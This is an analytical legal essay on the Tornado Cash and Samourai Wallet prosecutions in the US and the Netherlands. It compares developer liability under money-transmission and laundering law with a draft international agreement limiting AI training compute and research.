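Section 1960 punishes anyone who knowingly "conducts, controls, manages, supervises, directs, or owns" all or part of an unlicensed money transmitting business. None of these verbs obviously describes a person who only writes a program. The statute defines money transmitting broadly, as transferring funds on behalf of the public by any means.

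A business counts as unlicensed if it falls under any of three branches of the law. Branch (A) covers a business that lacks a state licence where the state makes that a crime, and branch (B) covers one that has not registered with the US Treasury. Branch (C), which Congress added in the 2001 Patriot Act, covers a business that moves funds the defendant knows came from a crime, or funds intended to support one.

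The word "unlicensed" is misleading when prosecutors use branch (C). Suppose a woman runs a money-transfer shop with every licence and registration she needs. If a customer tells her that his cash comes from a burglary and she sends it to his cousin anyway, she has run an "unlicensed" business under branch (C).

The charge against Storm originally relied on both (B) and (C). White explains that prosecutors dropped (B), the allegation that he had failed to register, in May 2025 because a Justice Department memo had told them not to bring such charges over digital assets. They kept (C), and the jury convicted him under it, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an update by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm.

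By the time of the trial, registration was no longer at issue. Prosecutors had to prove that Storm knew about the criminal funds, so a licence would not have protected him. Several law firms misunderstood this after the trial. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr, writing on their blog Money Laundering News, attributed the conviction to Storm's decision not to register Tornado Cash and thought the jury did not need to find any tie to illicit funds. Venable (2025) likewise took the verdict to mean that projects like Tornado Cash cannot operate without the required licences.

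White thinks the change left the prosecution incoherent. Prosecutors still wanted to argue that Storm should have screened his customers and blocked criminals, but they could no longer argue that any regulation required him to. This is a fair complaint about some of their evidence, but a weaker objection to the charge itself, since branch (C) forbids knowingly moving criminal money whether or not the business must screen its customers.

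It is harder to say whether Tornado Cash was a money transmitting business at all. In 2020 the judge in *United States v. Harmon* held that Helix, a bitcoin mixer, was one on the facts alleged in the indictment. Helix's operator took custody of customers' coins, much as a money-transfer shop takes custody of cash, whereas no operator had custody of the ether in Tornado Cash. Storm's lawyers argued that someone who never holds money cannot transmit it, while prosecutors relied on the statute's words "by any and all means".

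When Storm asked the court to dismiss the case in 2024, prosecutors replied that he was disputing facts that a jury should decide, according to CoinDesk (2024). That September, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges. She held that section 1960 doesn't require a business to control the money it transfers. Other trial judges are free to disagree with her, and an appeals court could overrule her.

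### What the jury heard about the business

The four-week trial began in July 2025. According to Mayer Brown, another law firm, the two sides agreed that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he came to know criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it lawfully. Morris added in *The Storm Jury's Dilemma* that nobody claimed Storm had communicated with the criminals. The two sides disputed whether he ran the service and whether he wanted the criminals' business.

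Prosecutors relied heavily on the website to show that Storm ran Tornado Cash. Their witnesses testified that the founders controlled the site, through which most users reached the mixer. The Rage, a news site that covers financial surveillance, described this as central to the case. If the founders had taken the site down or added checks to it, most users would at least have noticed. Prosecutors also argued that once the founders knew criminals were using Tornado Cash, choosing not to shut it down was itself an act in support of the conspiracy.

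According to DL News' *Roman Storm prosecutors attack privacy 'distraction' in closing arguments*, the blockchain expert Matthew Edman and other defence witnesses testified that the founders had only narrow control over the system and none over its most important parts. Benjamin Gianforti, for the prosecution, told the jury that "decentralisation was the big lie".

That was an exaggeration, because nobody could alter the pools after 2020. But the prosecutors did not need to prove that the founders could stop every withdrawal. A man who runs the only convenient entrance to a building can be running a business there even if he can't demolish the building. The defence had a better argument against the alleged duty to shut the site down, because failing to stop a crime is not usually a crime, and inaction alone does not prove an agreement.

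In the indictment, prosecutors treated the relayer network as part of the service. From early 2022 a relayer had to stake TORN to join the official list, and the founders and early backers had reserved 30% of all TORN for themselves. More withdrawals through relayers could therefore increase demand for a token that the founders owned. The defence replied that Storm didn't profit from other people's use of the mixer. The pools paid him no fee, but he could still gain from their use through his tokens, just as a founder who owns shares in a company gains from its customers without charging them himself.

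Chainalysis, an analytics firm that helped investigators build the case against Storm, ran a relayer in 2022 to earn fees, according to court documents described in The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). This was awkward for the government, and Storm called it a double standard. Relaying withdrawals for a fee is in some ways closer to transmitting money than anything Storm did. However, branch (C) depends on knowledge, and the fees alone do not show what Chainalysis knew about the funds it relayed.

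The prosecutors put the founders' total profit at more than $12 million. They presented evidence that in August 2022 Storm sold about $8 million of TORN through the Russian branch of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using another person's account and a connection that made him appear to be in Russia. In chats shown to the jury, Storm told his co-founders that he had sent them 2.6 million each, which fits an equal three-way split. According to BeInCrypto, IRS agent Stephan George said the messages indicated that Storm had access to the funds. In another message, Semenov proposed sending some TORN later "to avoid getting busted".

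This evidence shows that the founders made money and tried to hide a sale, but it is weaker evidence of what they had agreed earlier. George dated one transfer of over $533,000 from the Binance account to 9 August 2022, the day after the Treasury announced its sanctions. People who panic after such an announcement may hide their assets whether or not they had agreed to help launderers.

David Patton, for the defence, denied that Storm had any financial interest in scammers using the mixer. He pointed out that the project had begun at a 2019 hackathon at Harvard and that a venture capital firm had invested $900,000 in it, which suggested that respectable people thought it legal. Gianforti compared Tornado Cash to a laundromat or restaurant that does real business but exists mainly to launder money.

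The figures do not support that comparison very well. Gianforti said that at least $1 billion in criminal money was deposited over two years, and that for brief periods it made up more than half of all deposits. Nadler and Schär counted $8.6 billion in deposits, so $1 billion would be about 12% of the total, and even the higher estimates they cite come to less than a third. But $1 billion is still a very large sum, and branch (C) does not require criminals to be the main customers.

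### The messages and the Lazarus Group

In March 2022, hackers stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. In April, the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group, and the Treasury sanctioned the address that held the stolen funds. Over the next few weeks, the hackers put hundreds of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash. Anyone could see the deposits on Ethereum's public ledger, and the founders watched them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York stressed that Storm kept the service running after the FBI had named the culprits.

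The founders responded by changing the service so they could announce that it complied with sanctions. Prosecutors alleged that the founders privately agreed the change would not work. A filter that blocks listed addresses is easy to get around, since a thief can move the coins to a new address before depositing them. Storm's lawyers cited the founders' efforts to block users from certain places, and their discussions about blocking particular users, as evidence that they took the problem seriously.

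The private chats about the filter were probably the strongest evidence against Storm. They suggest that he knew sanctioned hackers were using the mixer and that he gave the public an assurance he did not believe. They do not prove that he wanted the hackers' business. The founders could have added a weak filter because they thought no effective one was possible, since the pools would accept deposits from anyone who bypassed the website.

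Patton made a similar argument about the other messages. He told the jury that if the founders had wanted criminals as customers, they would have celebrated the Ronin deposits and discussed how to attract more, but instead they panicked. Semenov had written that "shit" would "hit the fan", which prosecutors presented as proof that he knew about the hackers. Morris thought Gianforti sometimes stretched expressions of fear into admissions of guilt, but he found it more damaging that Storm had advised that their marketing should convey that Tornado Cash was "not entirely about helping bad guys". A jury could reasonably have read this as a clumsy joke or as an admission that helping bad guys was part of the purpose.

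The prosecutors also made a serious mistake in the indictment by attributing to Pertsev a chat message asking how someone would cash out 600 million. A CoinDesk journalist had written the message while researching the Axie theft, and Pertsev had only forwarded it. The prosecutors more or less admitted the error but argued that it was not material, and that Pertsev had adopted the question as his own by forwarding it. That argument is hard to take seriously, since people forward journalists' questions to show colleagues what the journalists asked.

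### The scam victim

The prosecution's first witness, Hanfeng Lin, had lost about $250,000 to a scammer who first contacted her on WhatsApp. A company that offers to trace stolen cryptocurrency told her that $150,000 of it had gone to Tornado Cash. She wrote to the developers and got no answer. Blockworks' *'He lied'* reports that prosecutor Kevin Mosley had accused Storm in the opening statement of lying to victims of hacks and scams by telling them he could do nothing to help.

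Two independent investigators, Taylor Monahan and a researcher known as zachxbt, retraced the money and concluded that Lin's funds may never have reached Tornado Cash. The scammer had used a swap service, which combines many customers' deposits. The tracing company seems to have mistaken other customers' payments for the scammer's.

George tried to defend the link with an accounting method called "last in, first out". Suppose a swap service receives $100 from Ann and then $100 from Ben, and later pays $100 into Tornado Cash. The method assigns that payment to Ben because his money arrived last, even if Ann asked for the transfer. It cannot identify who sent a payment, though it is a reasonable convention for valuing goods in a warehouse. Failla let the jury hear this testimony over the defence's objection. On cross-examination, George agreed that it did not prove the scammer had moved Lin's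 money into Tornado Cash.

Even if the money had gone there, Storm could not have returned it or told Lin where it went next. Mosley's accusation holds only if "help" includes protecting future victims, for instance by adding better checks to the website. White concluded from episodes like this that the government's case had collapsed. That seems too strong, since the evidence about the Ronin money did not depend on Lin, but such episodes are a reason to treat the rest of the government's tracing with some care.

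### The closing arguments and the verdict

Storm did not testify. In closing arguments, Gianforti called privacy a "cover story" and asked whether anonymity wasn't just another word for concealment. Patton answered that many useful things also help criminals, including the mobile phones the jurors handed in at the courthouse each morning. He told the jurors that Storm's knowing about a criminal user was not enough to convict him, and that they had to find that his goal was to further the crime.

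The jury began deliberating on 30 July 2025 and sent Judge Failla several questions about the evidence and the law. On 6 August the jurors found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. They could not agree on the laundering or sanctions charges, and Failla declared a mistrial on those two counts.

The verdict on section 1960 means that the twelve jurors believed the government had proved that charge beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) gave them a verdict form with one line for each count and boxes for guilty and not guilty, and told them to write nothing else except their signatures and the date. The form doesn't show whether the website, the relayers or the tokens persuaded them that Storm was running a business.

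Mayer Brown inferred that the jury had rejected Storm's argument that he lacked control over who used the mixer. That is plausible, because a juror who thought he controlled nothing important would have had trouble finding that he agreed to run a business. The split between the counts may mean that all the jurors thought he knowingly let criminal money through, but only some thought he shared the criminals' aim of hiding it. Or they may have compromised on the charge with the lowest sentence.

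Federal juries must be unanimous to acquit or to convict, so on each of the two deadlocked counts at least one juror was unwilling to acquit Storm and at least one was unwilling to convict him. The constitutional rule against trying someone twice for the same crime does not normally prevent a retrial after a jury fails to agree.

No later court has to follow the jury's verdict against Storm, because a jury only decides whether the facts fit the law as the judge explains it. Venable nonetheless called the conviction an "important precedent", and the Blockchain Association, a trade group, called it a dangerous one for open-source developers. A binding precedent would have to come from an appeals court, which could uphold or reject Failla's reading of section 1960. For now, the verdict is a practical warning to developers, who know, as prosecutors do, that a jury may convict the developer of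 a mixer that never takes custody of anyone's money.

### The motion for acquittal and the retrial

After the verdict, prosecutors asked Failla to send Storm to jail, but she let him stay free on bail. She said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play" and that the section 1960 count raised perhaps the most interesting legal issues, which gave him every reason to stay and fight the conviction.

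On 30 September 2025 Storm's lawyers asked the judge to acquit him on all three counts under Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The rule lets a judge set aside a guilty verdict, or acquit on a count that divided the jury, if no reasonable jury could convict even when the evidence is viewed in the way most favourable to the prosecution. Judges rarely grant such motions. The defence argued that failing to prevent a bad act is different from agreeing to assist it. The prosecutors filed a 105-page response in November and the defence a 59-page reply in December, according to Inner City Press (2026), which covers the Manhattan courts.

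Failla heard oral argument on 9 April 2026. Storm's lawyers argued that Tornado Cash was legal, and that updating and maintaining a service ordinary people used did not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also used it. Prosecutors answered that his work had helped the launderers and earned him money. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that one prosecutor caused a stir by implying that any user whose funds had mixed with criminal funds might be liable too. Such a rule would make criminals of people who only wanted privacy, and it is far broader than the government needed to defend its case against Storm.

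Much of the hearing was about venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case in a district where part of the crime took place. Storm lived in Washington State. The government's links to New York included an investor, a hacker, a lawyer for a hacked exchange, and a cloud service that Tornado Cash paid through a Manhattan bank the service used. The defence replied that the investor's funding was irrelevant, that the hacker had not used Tornado Cash for anything illegal, and that paying for a cloud service did not advance a criminal conspiracy.

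These links look weak, and venue can decide a case. In May 2025 another judge in the same court threw out the conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, a cryptocurrency trader, partly because prosecutors had not tied his trading closely enough to New York, as Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains. But in September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected a venue challenge when it upheld the conviction of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, another mixer. If Storm won on venue, other developers would learn almost nothing from the decision about whether running a mixer is a crime.

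The lawyers barely discussed free speech or section 1960 at the hearing, though Storm had warned in his written motion that convicting him would criminalise publishing decentralised software. His lawyers also cited a recent Supreme Court ruling that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' music piracy. Prosecutors called the ruling irrelevant to Storm's conduct.

If the judge sets aside the guilty verdict, the government can appeal, because an appeals court could simply restore it. But if she acquits Storm on the two counts that divided the jury, the rule against double jeopardy stops the government from appealing or retrying him on them. If she denies the motion, the retrial goes ahead and Storm can appeal after sentencing.

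Prosecutors had told Failla in March that they wanted to retry Storm on the laundering and sanctions charges, and proposed starting in October 2026. The defence said it was premature to set a date before she ruled on the motion. On 25 August 2026 she set the retrial for 26 April 2027, though she had still not ruled on the motion more than four months after the hearing. The two charges carry a combined maximum sentence of 40 years. If the new jury acquitted Storm of both, he would still face sentencing for the section 1960 conviction unless Failla or an appeals court overturned it.

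### The Samourai Wallet developers

The same US Attorney's Office used the same statute against Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, who developed Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Superseding Indictment* alleges that the two men developed, marketed and operated it from about 2015 until February 2024 and earned millions of dollars in fees. According to the IRS, the charges covered over $2 billion in unlawful transactions and more than $100 million in laundered funds from dark web markets, hacks and frauds. Police arrested Rodriguez in the United States and Hill in Portugal in April 2024.

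Samourai's mixer, Whirlpool, combined several users' payments into one transaction. If five people each put in the same amount of bitcoin and each name a new address to receive it, the joint transaction has five equal inputs and five equal outputs, so an observer can't tell which output belongs to whom. Each user approved the transaction with his own private key, and the developers could never take anyone's coins. But a server they ran had to find the five users and assemble the transaction. They also sold a feature called Ricochet, which sent coins through extra addresses to make them harder to trace.

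Rodriguez and Hill had a weaker version of Storm's defence. Like him, they never held users' money, but their server took part in every mix. The mixer stopped when the authorities seized the server, whereas nobody could stop the Tornado Cash pools. Their words were also more incriminating than Storm's. Prosecutors quoted a message in which Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", and cited evidence that Hill had recommended Whirlpool on a dark web forum to someone who wanted to clean dirty coins.

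The Samourai developers did have one promising argument. In 2023, before prosecutors brought the case, staff at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network told them that Samourai probably didn't count as a money services business under the agency's guidance, because it never took custody of users' funds. The defence learned of this only in 2025. Prosecutors said the staff's view was informal and did not decide what section 1960 means. The criminal statute may therefore reach further than the regulator's own rules, and it would have been hard for the developers to find that out by reading the guidance.

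No court has applied these ideas to AI training, but a training run that one organisation coordinates on volunteers' computers resembles Whirlpool more than it resembles the Tornado Cash pools. In both Whirlpool and such a run, other people supply what the system needs, and a central server decides who works with whom. Under a ban that punished anyone who "conducts" or "manages" a training run, prosecutors could describe the person running that server much as they described Rodriguez and Hill. It would be harder to describe someone who only wrote the training code that way.

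Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty on 30 July 2025, the day of the closing arguments in Storm's trial. They admitted conspiring to run a money transmitting business that moved funds they knew to be criminal, the same branch of section 1960 that the jury applied to Storm a week later. In return, prosecutors dropped the laundering charge, which carried a maximum of 20 years. The pleas are weak evidence of how a court would have decided the legal questions, because a defendant who faces 25 years may sensibly accept a maximum of five even if he has a good argument. By pleading guilty, the two men also gave up the chance to have an appeals court consider whether their software transmitted money.

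In November 2025 Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four. She fined each $250,000. Supporters campaigned for a pardon, and in December President Trump told reporters he would look at Rodriguez's case. Rodriguez reported to prison a few days later.

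## The view that building a tool can itself be laundering, and the case against Alexey Pertsev

American prosecutors accused Storm and the Samourai developers of running businesses, but Dutch prosecutors accused Alexey Pertsev, who built Tornado Cash with Storm and Semenov, of laundering the money himself. They did so although he had never held the stolen coins and nothing suggests that he knew the thieves. On 14 May 2024 the Court of East Brabant (2024), a district court in 's-Hertogenbosch, convicted him. Its three judges held that people who design a program to conceal where money comes from, and who accept that much of it will be stolen, commit laundering themselves. No other court in the PGP or mixer cases has made so broad a ruling.

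Dutch investigators opened the case on 21 July 2022, after news reports and complaints that hackers were hiding stolen money in Tornado Cash. The project's GitHub page showed that Pertsev, a Russian living near Amsterdam, was one of its three main programmers. The investigation had already been running for more than two weeks when the US sanctions were imposed on 8 August, and the authorities arrested him two days later. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Remand suspect Tornado Cash extended by 90 days* (2022) described him as suspected of facilitating laundering by offering the mixer "as a service", which sounds much like the American theory. By the trial, prosecutors were arguing that he and his colleagues had concealed the money themselves by developing, offering and improving the mixer.

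### How a program can launder money

Dutch law treats several kinds of act as money laundering. One is acquiring, possessing, transferring or using criminal property, which the court said requires some actual control over the property. Another is concealing or disguising where property came from, where it went or who owns it, which does not require control. For example, a dealer who forges papers for a stolen painting disguises its origin even if the painting never leaves the thief's house. Prosecutors charged Pertsev with concealing and disguising, so it did not help him that the mixer never takes custody of anyone's ether.

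The judges added that a person can conceal property, even if it stays visible, by creating a "fog" in which nobody can establish its origin or owner with any certainty. The act must aim at that result and be suited to it. They found that Tornado Cash met both conditions, because its makers had launched it in August 2019 with an article promising completely anonymous transactions, and its pools broke the trail between deposit and withdrawal.

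The court rejected the argument by Pertsev's lawyers that only the user launders money, by misusing a privacy tool. It reasoned that when a thief deposits stolen ether, Tornado Cash carries out the concealment, so the mixer is more than the thief's instrument. The thief may also be guilty, but of a different act, such as moving the stolen coins.

### How the court counted the money

The charge covered 535,809 ether from 36 hacks, worth about $1.2 billion. The Ronin theft, by far the largest, accounted for about a third of the ether. Investigators had included only publicly reported hacks in which the thieves took more than $5 million. Without those two limits, the total rose to $2.2 billion, nearly 30% of all the ether deposited. The judges thought even this figure might be too low, because it left out crimes other than hacking.

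The conviction covers only the $1.2 billion, but some accounts confuse the two totals. DL News' *Pertsev's guilty verdict in Tornado Cash case* says the judges convicted him over $2.2 billion, and Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the court's own English summary, begins with "over 2 billion". The judges used the larger figure to show how likely any given deposit was to have come from a crime and to describe how serious the offence was.

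### Why the court held the makers responsible

The judges held Pertsev and the other two founders responsible for what Tornado Cash did because it worked as they had designed it to. Pertsev said that he and the team had written the code for the pools, the website and the relayer software. The judges found that the three founders had also managed the project, spoken for it in the media and kept working on it after the launch. They did not accept the immutability of its contracts as an excuse, since the founders had chosen to make them that way.

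In December 2020 the founders handed governance of the project to holders of its TORN token. The court thought this changed nothing, because token holders could not take over responsibility for pools they could not alter. It also doubted that the founders had given up power. A major proposal could pass with as few as 25,000 votes cast, far fewer than the founders and their early backers together held, and the team sometimes made changes without asking the token holders.

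Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, quoted by Blockworks, took the ruling to mean that people can be criminally responsible "merely for inventing a crypto system". That is close to the judges' reasoning on responsibility, which they based mainly on the program's design. But they also needed to find intent, and for that they relied heavily on what Pertsev did in the three years after the launch. Someone who published a similar program and then left it alone would have a better defence than he did.

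### How the court found conditional intent

Because conditional intent was enough, prosecutors only had to prove that Pertsev knowingly accepted a considerable chance that criminals would use the mixer, not that he wanted them to. This acceptance distinguishes conditional intent from carelessness. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road accepts that he may hit a car, even if he hopes to miss, whereas a man who stacks the bricks badly but trusts that they will stay put is only careless.

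The judges first considered how likely criminals were to use the mixer, and called it well known that criminals use mixers. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had reported this in 2014, and the Dutch Financial Intelligence Unit had listed the use of a mixer as a sign of laundering since August 2017. The court therefore held that the founders could foresee criminal deposits from the start, and that the figure of nearly 30% confirmed the risk. But that figure covers the mixer's whole life, so it is poor evidence of what Pertsev could have expected when he wrote the first version in 2019.

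The evidence of what he knew later is much stronger. He belonged to chat groups that discussed articles about the hacks and about stolen ether entering Tornado Cash, and he admitted that he knew of such articles. His phone held requests for help from police forces and private parties. He and his co-founders discussed the Ronin theft before almost $450 million of the proceeds went through the mixer between 5 April and 19 May 2022. According to DL News' *Alexey Pertsev's 'lol' about Ronin hack questioned in Tornado Cash trial*, he had answered "lol" when he learned that it took five days for anyone to notice the theft. The tasteless joke proves only that he knew about the hack.

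The judges cited what Pertsev went on to build as evidence that he accepted the risk. The 100-ether pool let people move large sums in few transactions, and it received most of the stolen ether. Users did not have to identify themselves on the website. Pertsev wrote the first relayer software and remained its most active developer, and the Ronin hackers used relayers to withdraw their money. In May 2020 the team gave up its power over the pool contracts. Pertsev never distanced himself from the project and worked on it until his arrest.

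Nearly all of these features would also appeal to an honest person who wanted privacy, and the court itself found that the founders had aimed from the start to build the best possible privacy tool. Its inference is therefore fairly harsh, because it implies that a developer who learns that many criminals use his privacy software, and then improves the privacy, accepts the crimes unless he also does something effective against them.

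### The defences the court rejected

Pertsev's lawyers argued that the team had tried to prevent misuse. In June 2020 it introduced a compliance tool that let users prove where their money came from, for example to a cryptocurrency exchange. The judges answered that thieves would not use it. The filter for sanctioned addresses also did little to help Pertsev's defense, because he admitted he had known beforehand that it would not stop hackers.

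Pertsev also said that he could do nothing about misuse because nobody could change the contracts. The presiding judge, Henrieke Slaar, said that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in". The court thought he still had other options, such as no longer promoting the mixer or publicly warning people about its misuse. Either step would have been evidence that he did not accept the thefts, even though it would not have stopped a determined thief.

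The founders had taken legal advice, and Pertsev said their lawyers told them they had no duty to build in compliance measures. The court called this irrelevant. A pawnbroker may have no duty to photograph his customers, but he still can't buy a watch he knows is stolen. The judges were also unimpressed that Pertsev had worked openly under his own name, since people who act from an ideology must obey the same laws as everyone else.

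A more technical defence relied on a Dutch rule that protects communication services. Prosecutors cannot charge such a service over its users' crimes if it obeys an order to make the criminal data inaccessible, and they had never sent Pertsev an order. The judges said the rule did not apply because he had developed software for moving cryptocurrency and put it online. They then convicted him partly as an operator of Tornado Cash. The two findings are compatible, since a person can operate something that isn't a communication service, but together they made him liable as an operator without the protection an internet host would have had.

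### The sentence

The court sentenced Pertsev to 64 months in prison, as the prosecution had asked. That is two thirds of the eight-year maximum that DL News reported. The court deducted the time he had already spent in custody and confiscated his Porsche and about €1.9 million, nearly all of it in cryptocurrency.

The judges cited the sums involved, the damage to the financial system and the help the mixer had given to hackers linked to North Korea to justify the length of the sentence. They also held Pertsev's attitude against him. When victims and investigators wrote to the team, it sent them a standard reply saying it could do nothing. The judges said they had considered his personal circumstances, but they named none that counted in his favour.

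The weakest statement in the judgment is that Tornado Cash was inherently intended for criminals. The court itself found that over 70% of the deposited ether had no known link to hacking and that the founders' aim was privacy. The English summary says only that Tornado Cash "suits criminal use", which the evidence supports much better. With that wording, the judges could still have convicted Pertsev, but a 64-month sentence would have been harder to justify.

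### The appeal

Pertsev appealed within two days. His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, had already criticised the verdict in *Tornado Cash* (2024), a post on the website of her law firm, Hertoghs Advocaten. She mainly objected that the court treated the code as the offender. She wrote that only people and legal entities can commit crimes, and that Tornado Cash does nothing until a person makes a deposit.

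The wording of the judgment gives De Boer some support. In an unofficial English translation, it says that different "persons and/or instruments" can be guilty of laundering the same property. But an appeals court could correct this wording without acquitting Pertsev. A man who rigs a gun to fire at whoever opens a door is responsible for the shooting, even though the gun is not guilty of a crime. The court could likewise say that Pertsev used an automatic program to conceal stolen money. De Boer also objected that Pertsev had no contact with the people who deposited the money. That objection does not address the conviction, because the court convicted him of acting together with Storm and Semenov, not with the thieves.

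A court that took this route would have to say what Pertsev did and what he knew when he did it, and de Boer's criticism is stronger here. Pertsev wrote the core of the mixer in 2019 and 2020, but much of the best evidence of his knowledge comes from 2022. De Boer complained that the judgment does not say when the stolen money arrived or whether he knew of the particular deposits. The judges did give dates for the Ronin money and showed that he knew of that theft before the money arrived. For most of the other 35 hacks, their reasoning depends on his general awareness that stolen ether was coming in. But de Boer was wrong when she told DL News that common knowledge about mixers was almost the only evidence of intent, since the judges also cited Pertsev's chats, his phone and his own statements.

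According to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), she asked at Dutch Blockchain Week that year whether a person who cannot change a contract's code should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with it. The conviction covers only the period up to Pertsev's arrest, so it does not settle this. But the judges held the founders responsible because of how they designed the pools, and that reasoning could apply indefinitely. Their reasoning on intent is more favorable to a developer, who could at least stop working on the program and warn people about it.

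De Boer also compares Pertsev to the maker of a getaway car. In their report for the defence, Tuminelli and colleagues extend the comparison to a hypothetical email company that keeps paying for its servers after learning that a fraudster has an account, and to a team that keeps fixing bugs in a payment app after someone has laundered money through it. They argue that under the Dutch theory, developers would have to foresee every misuse and shut down as soon as their precautions failed.

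The judgment doesn't go that far. Driving is not itself robbery, even in a getaway car, and delivering an email is not itself fraud. But concealing the origin of stolen money is itself laundering when the person responsible has the necessary intent, and Tornado Cash concealed the origin of every deposit. The judges also relied on a very high share of stolen money rather than on a single bad customer. A better example for the defence would be a cryptocurrency that hides all payments by default. Its designers also build concealment into a program and know that criminals like it, and the judgment gives them little idea of how much criminal use would make them launderers.

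If a court ever applied this theory to AI training, it would probably treat ordinary training code as more like the car, because researchers also use it for small, lawful runs. A program designed to automatically link volunteers' computers for a single training run above a legal limit would be closer to Tornado Cash, because using it as intended would be illegal. A court that followed the Pertsev judgment could treat the program's designers as having conducted the training themselves, even if they had never met the volunteers.

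De Boer told DL News in February 2025 that European law protects financial privacy and that the mixer's decentralised design served this right. The trial judges discussed privacy mostly as the founders' ideology and said little about the rights of honest users, so the appeals court can still consider the argument properly.

The defence is also challenging the evidence. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) describes a preliminary hearing using an account by Sjors Provoost, a Bitcoin developer who attended and opposes the verdict. The defence said that prosecutors had relied on press reports to prove the hacks, and that the sums at some addresses did not match the government's figures. An expert witness said the figures differed because Chainalysis software had grouped several addresses together. The defence asked for access to the software, and the court was due to decide on 2 October 2025.

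The defence also questioned the evidence that thieves had used the founders' website. That evidence came from 123 entries in one relayer's records, covering a single week. The trial court did not require prosecutors to prove that Pertsev could control or stop the service, but L33tz thought they had to and so considered this point crucial. The website matters more as a link between his later work and the thefts, and the relayers are another. If the defence discredits the tracing, it may reduce the $1.2 billion figure considerably, but the theory of liability would still hold as long as prosecutors could prove some of the larger thefts.

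Pertsev went straight from the courtroom into custody in May 2024, and a court refused to release him that July. He was released in February 2025 to prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch had not announced a hearing date, and the moderator at Dutch Blockchain Week hoped for a hearing in 2027.

### What the judgment binds

A Dutch district court cannot set a binding precedent, although De Boer has promised to overturn "this precedent". The judgment applies only to Pertsev's case, and it is not final while his appeal is pending. Other Dutch judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but they are free to reject it. The appeals court will consider the facts and the law again, and it could acquit Pertsev, change his sentence or convict him on narrower grounds. Either side could then take questions of law to the Dutch Supreme Court, whose interpretation lower courts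 would follow in practice.

The Dutch judges were interpreting a Dutch offence with a Dutch standard of intent, so their judgment has no authority in the United States. Van Valkenburgh said in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* that the verdict should not affect Storm's trial. The jury in that trial later failed to agree on the laundering charge.

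American rulings have no authority over Dutch judges either. In November 2024 the appeals court in *Van Loon* held that the immutable contracts were not the property of a foreign person or group, so the Treasury could not sanction them. DL News' *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from 'relevant' Tornado Cash ruling* reported that de Boer was considering using parts of the opinion. The opinion may help her explain how the contracts work and why honest people use them, but it does not rebut the Dutch judges' reasoning, because they never said that Pertsev owned the pools.

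## The view that dangerous methods should be kept from publication

The Dutch judges convicted Pertsev after thieves had already moved a fortune through his software. People who want to restrict dangerous research think that for some kinds of knowledge, waiting for misuse is too late. If a locksmith publishes a flaw in a popular lock, burglars may rob some houses, but the police can arrest them and the owners can change their locks. If a scientist publishes a way to make a virus far deadlier, no arrest will undo the harm, and her good intentions don't affect what readers do with the method. On this view, the law should stop publication even if the author means well and nobody has misused anything yet.

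In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed application of this idea to AI, the draft MIRI agreement, which they wrote as a model for governments. They fear that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) with present methods would plausibly cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts its development, possibly for decades. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

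### Limits on training and chips

The draft has different rules for training runs of different sizes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. U.S. and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only techniques on an official list. The coalition's technical body could exempt particular projects, such as medical ones, from the limits.

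The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. So they chose a limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, to leave room for error.

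A second rule would require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. On the draft's assumptions, that many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they are networked to work together, as when volunteers link their computers for a single large run.

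The draft binds only states. Each state promises to prohibit training runs above the limits and not to permit anyone in its territory to conduct them. The draft doesn't create a criminal offence of illegal training or set prison terms, so national legislators would have to write the offence. They would also have to decide how to handle a clause under which any unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Governments can agree to assume this about each other, but an American prosecutor normally has to prove what a defendant intended.

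### The ban on research, teaching and publishing

Article VIII extends the restrictions from training runs to research. It covers research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. It also covers distributed or decentralised training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the training limits. Research for a particular purpose, such as discovering drugs, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

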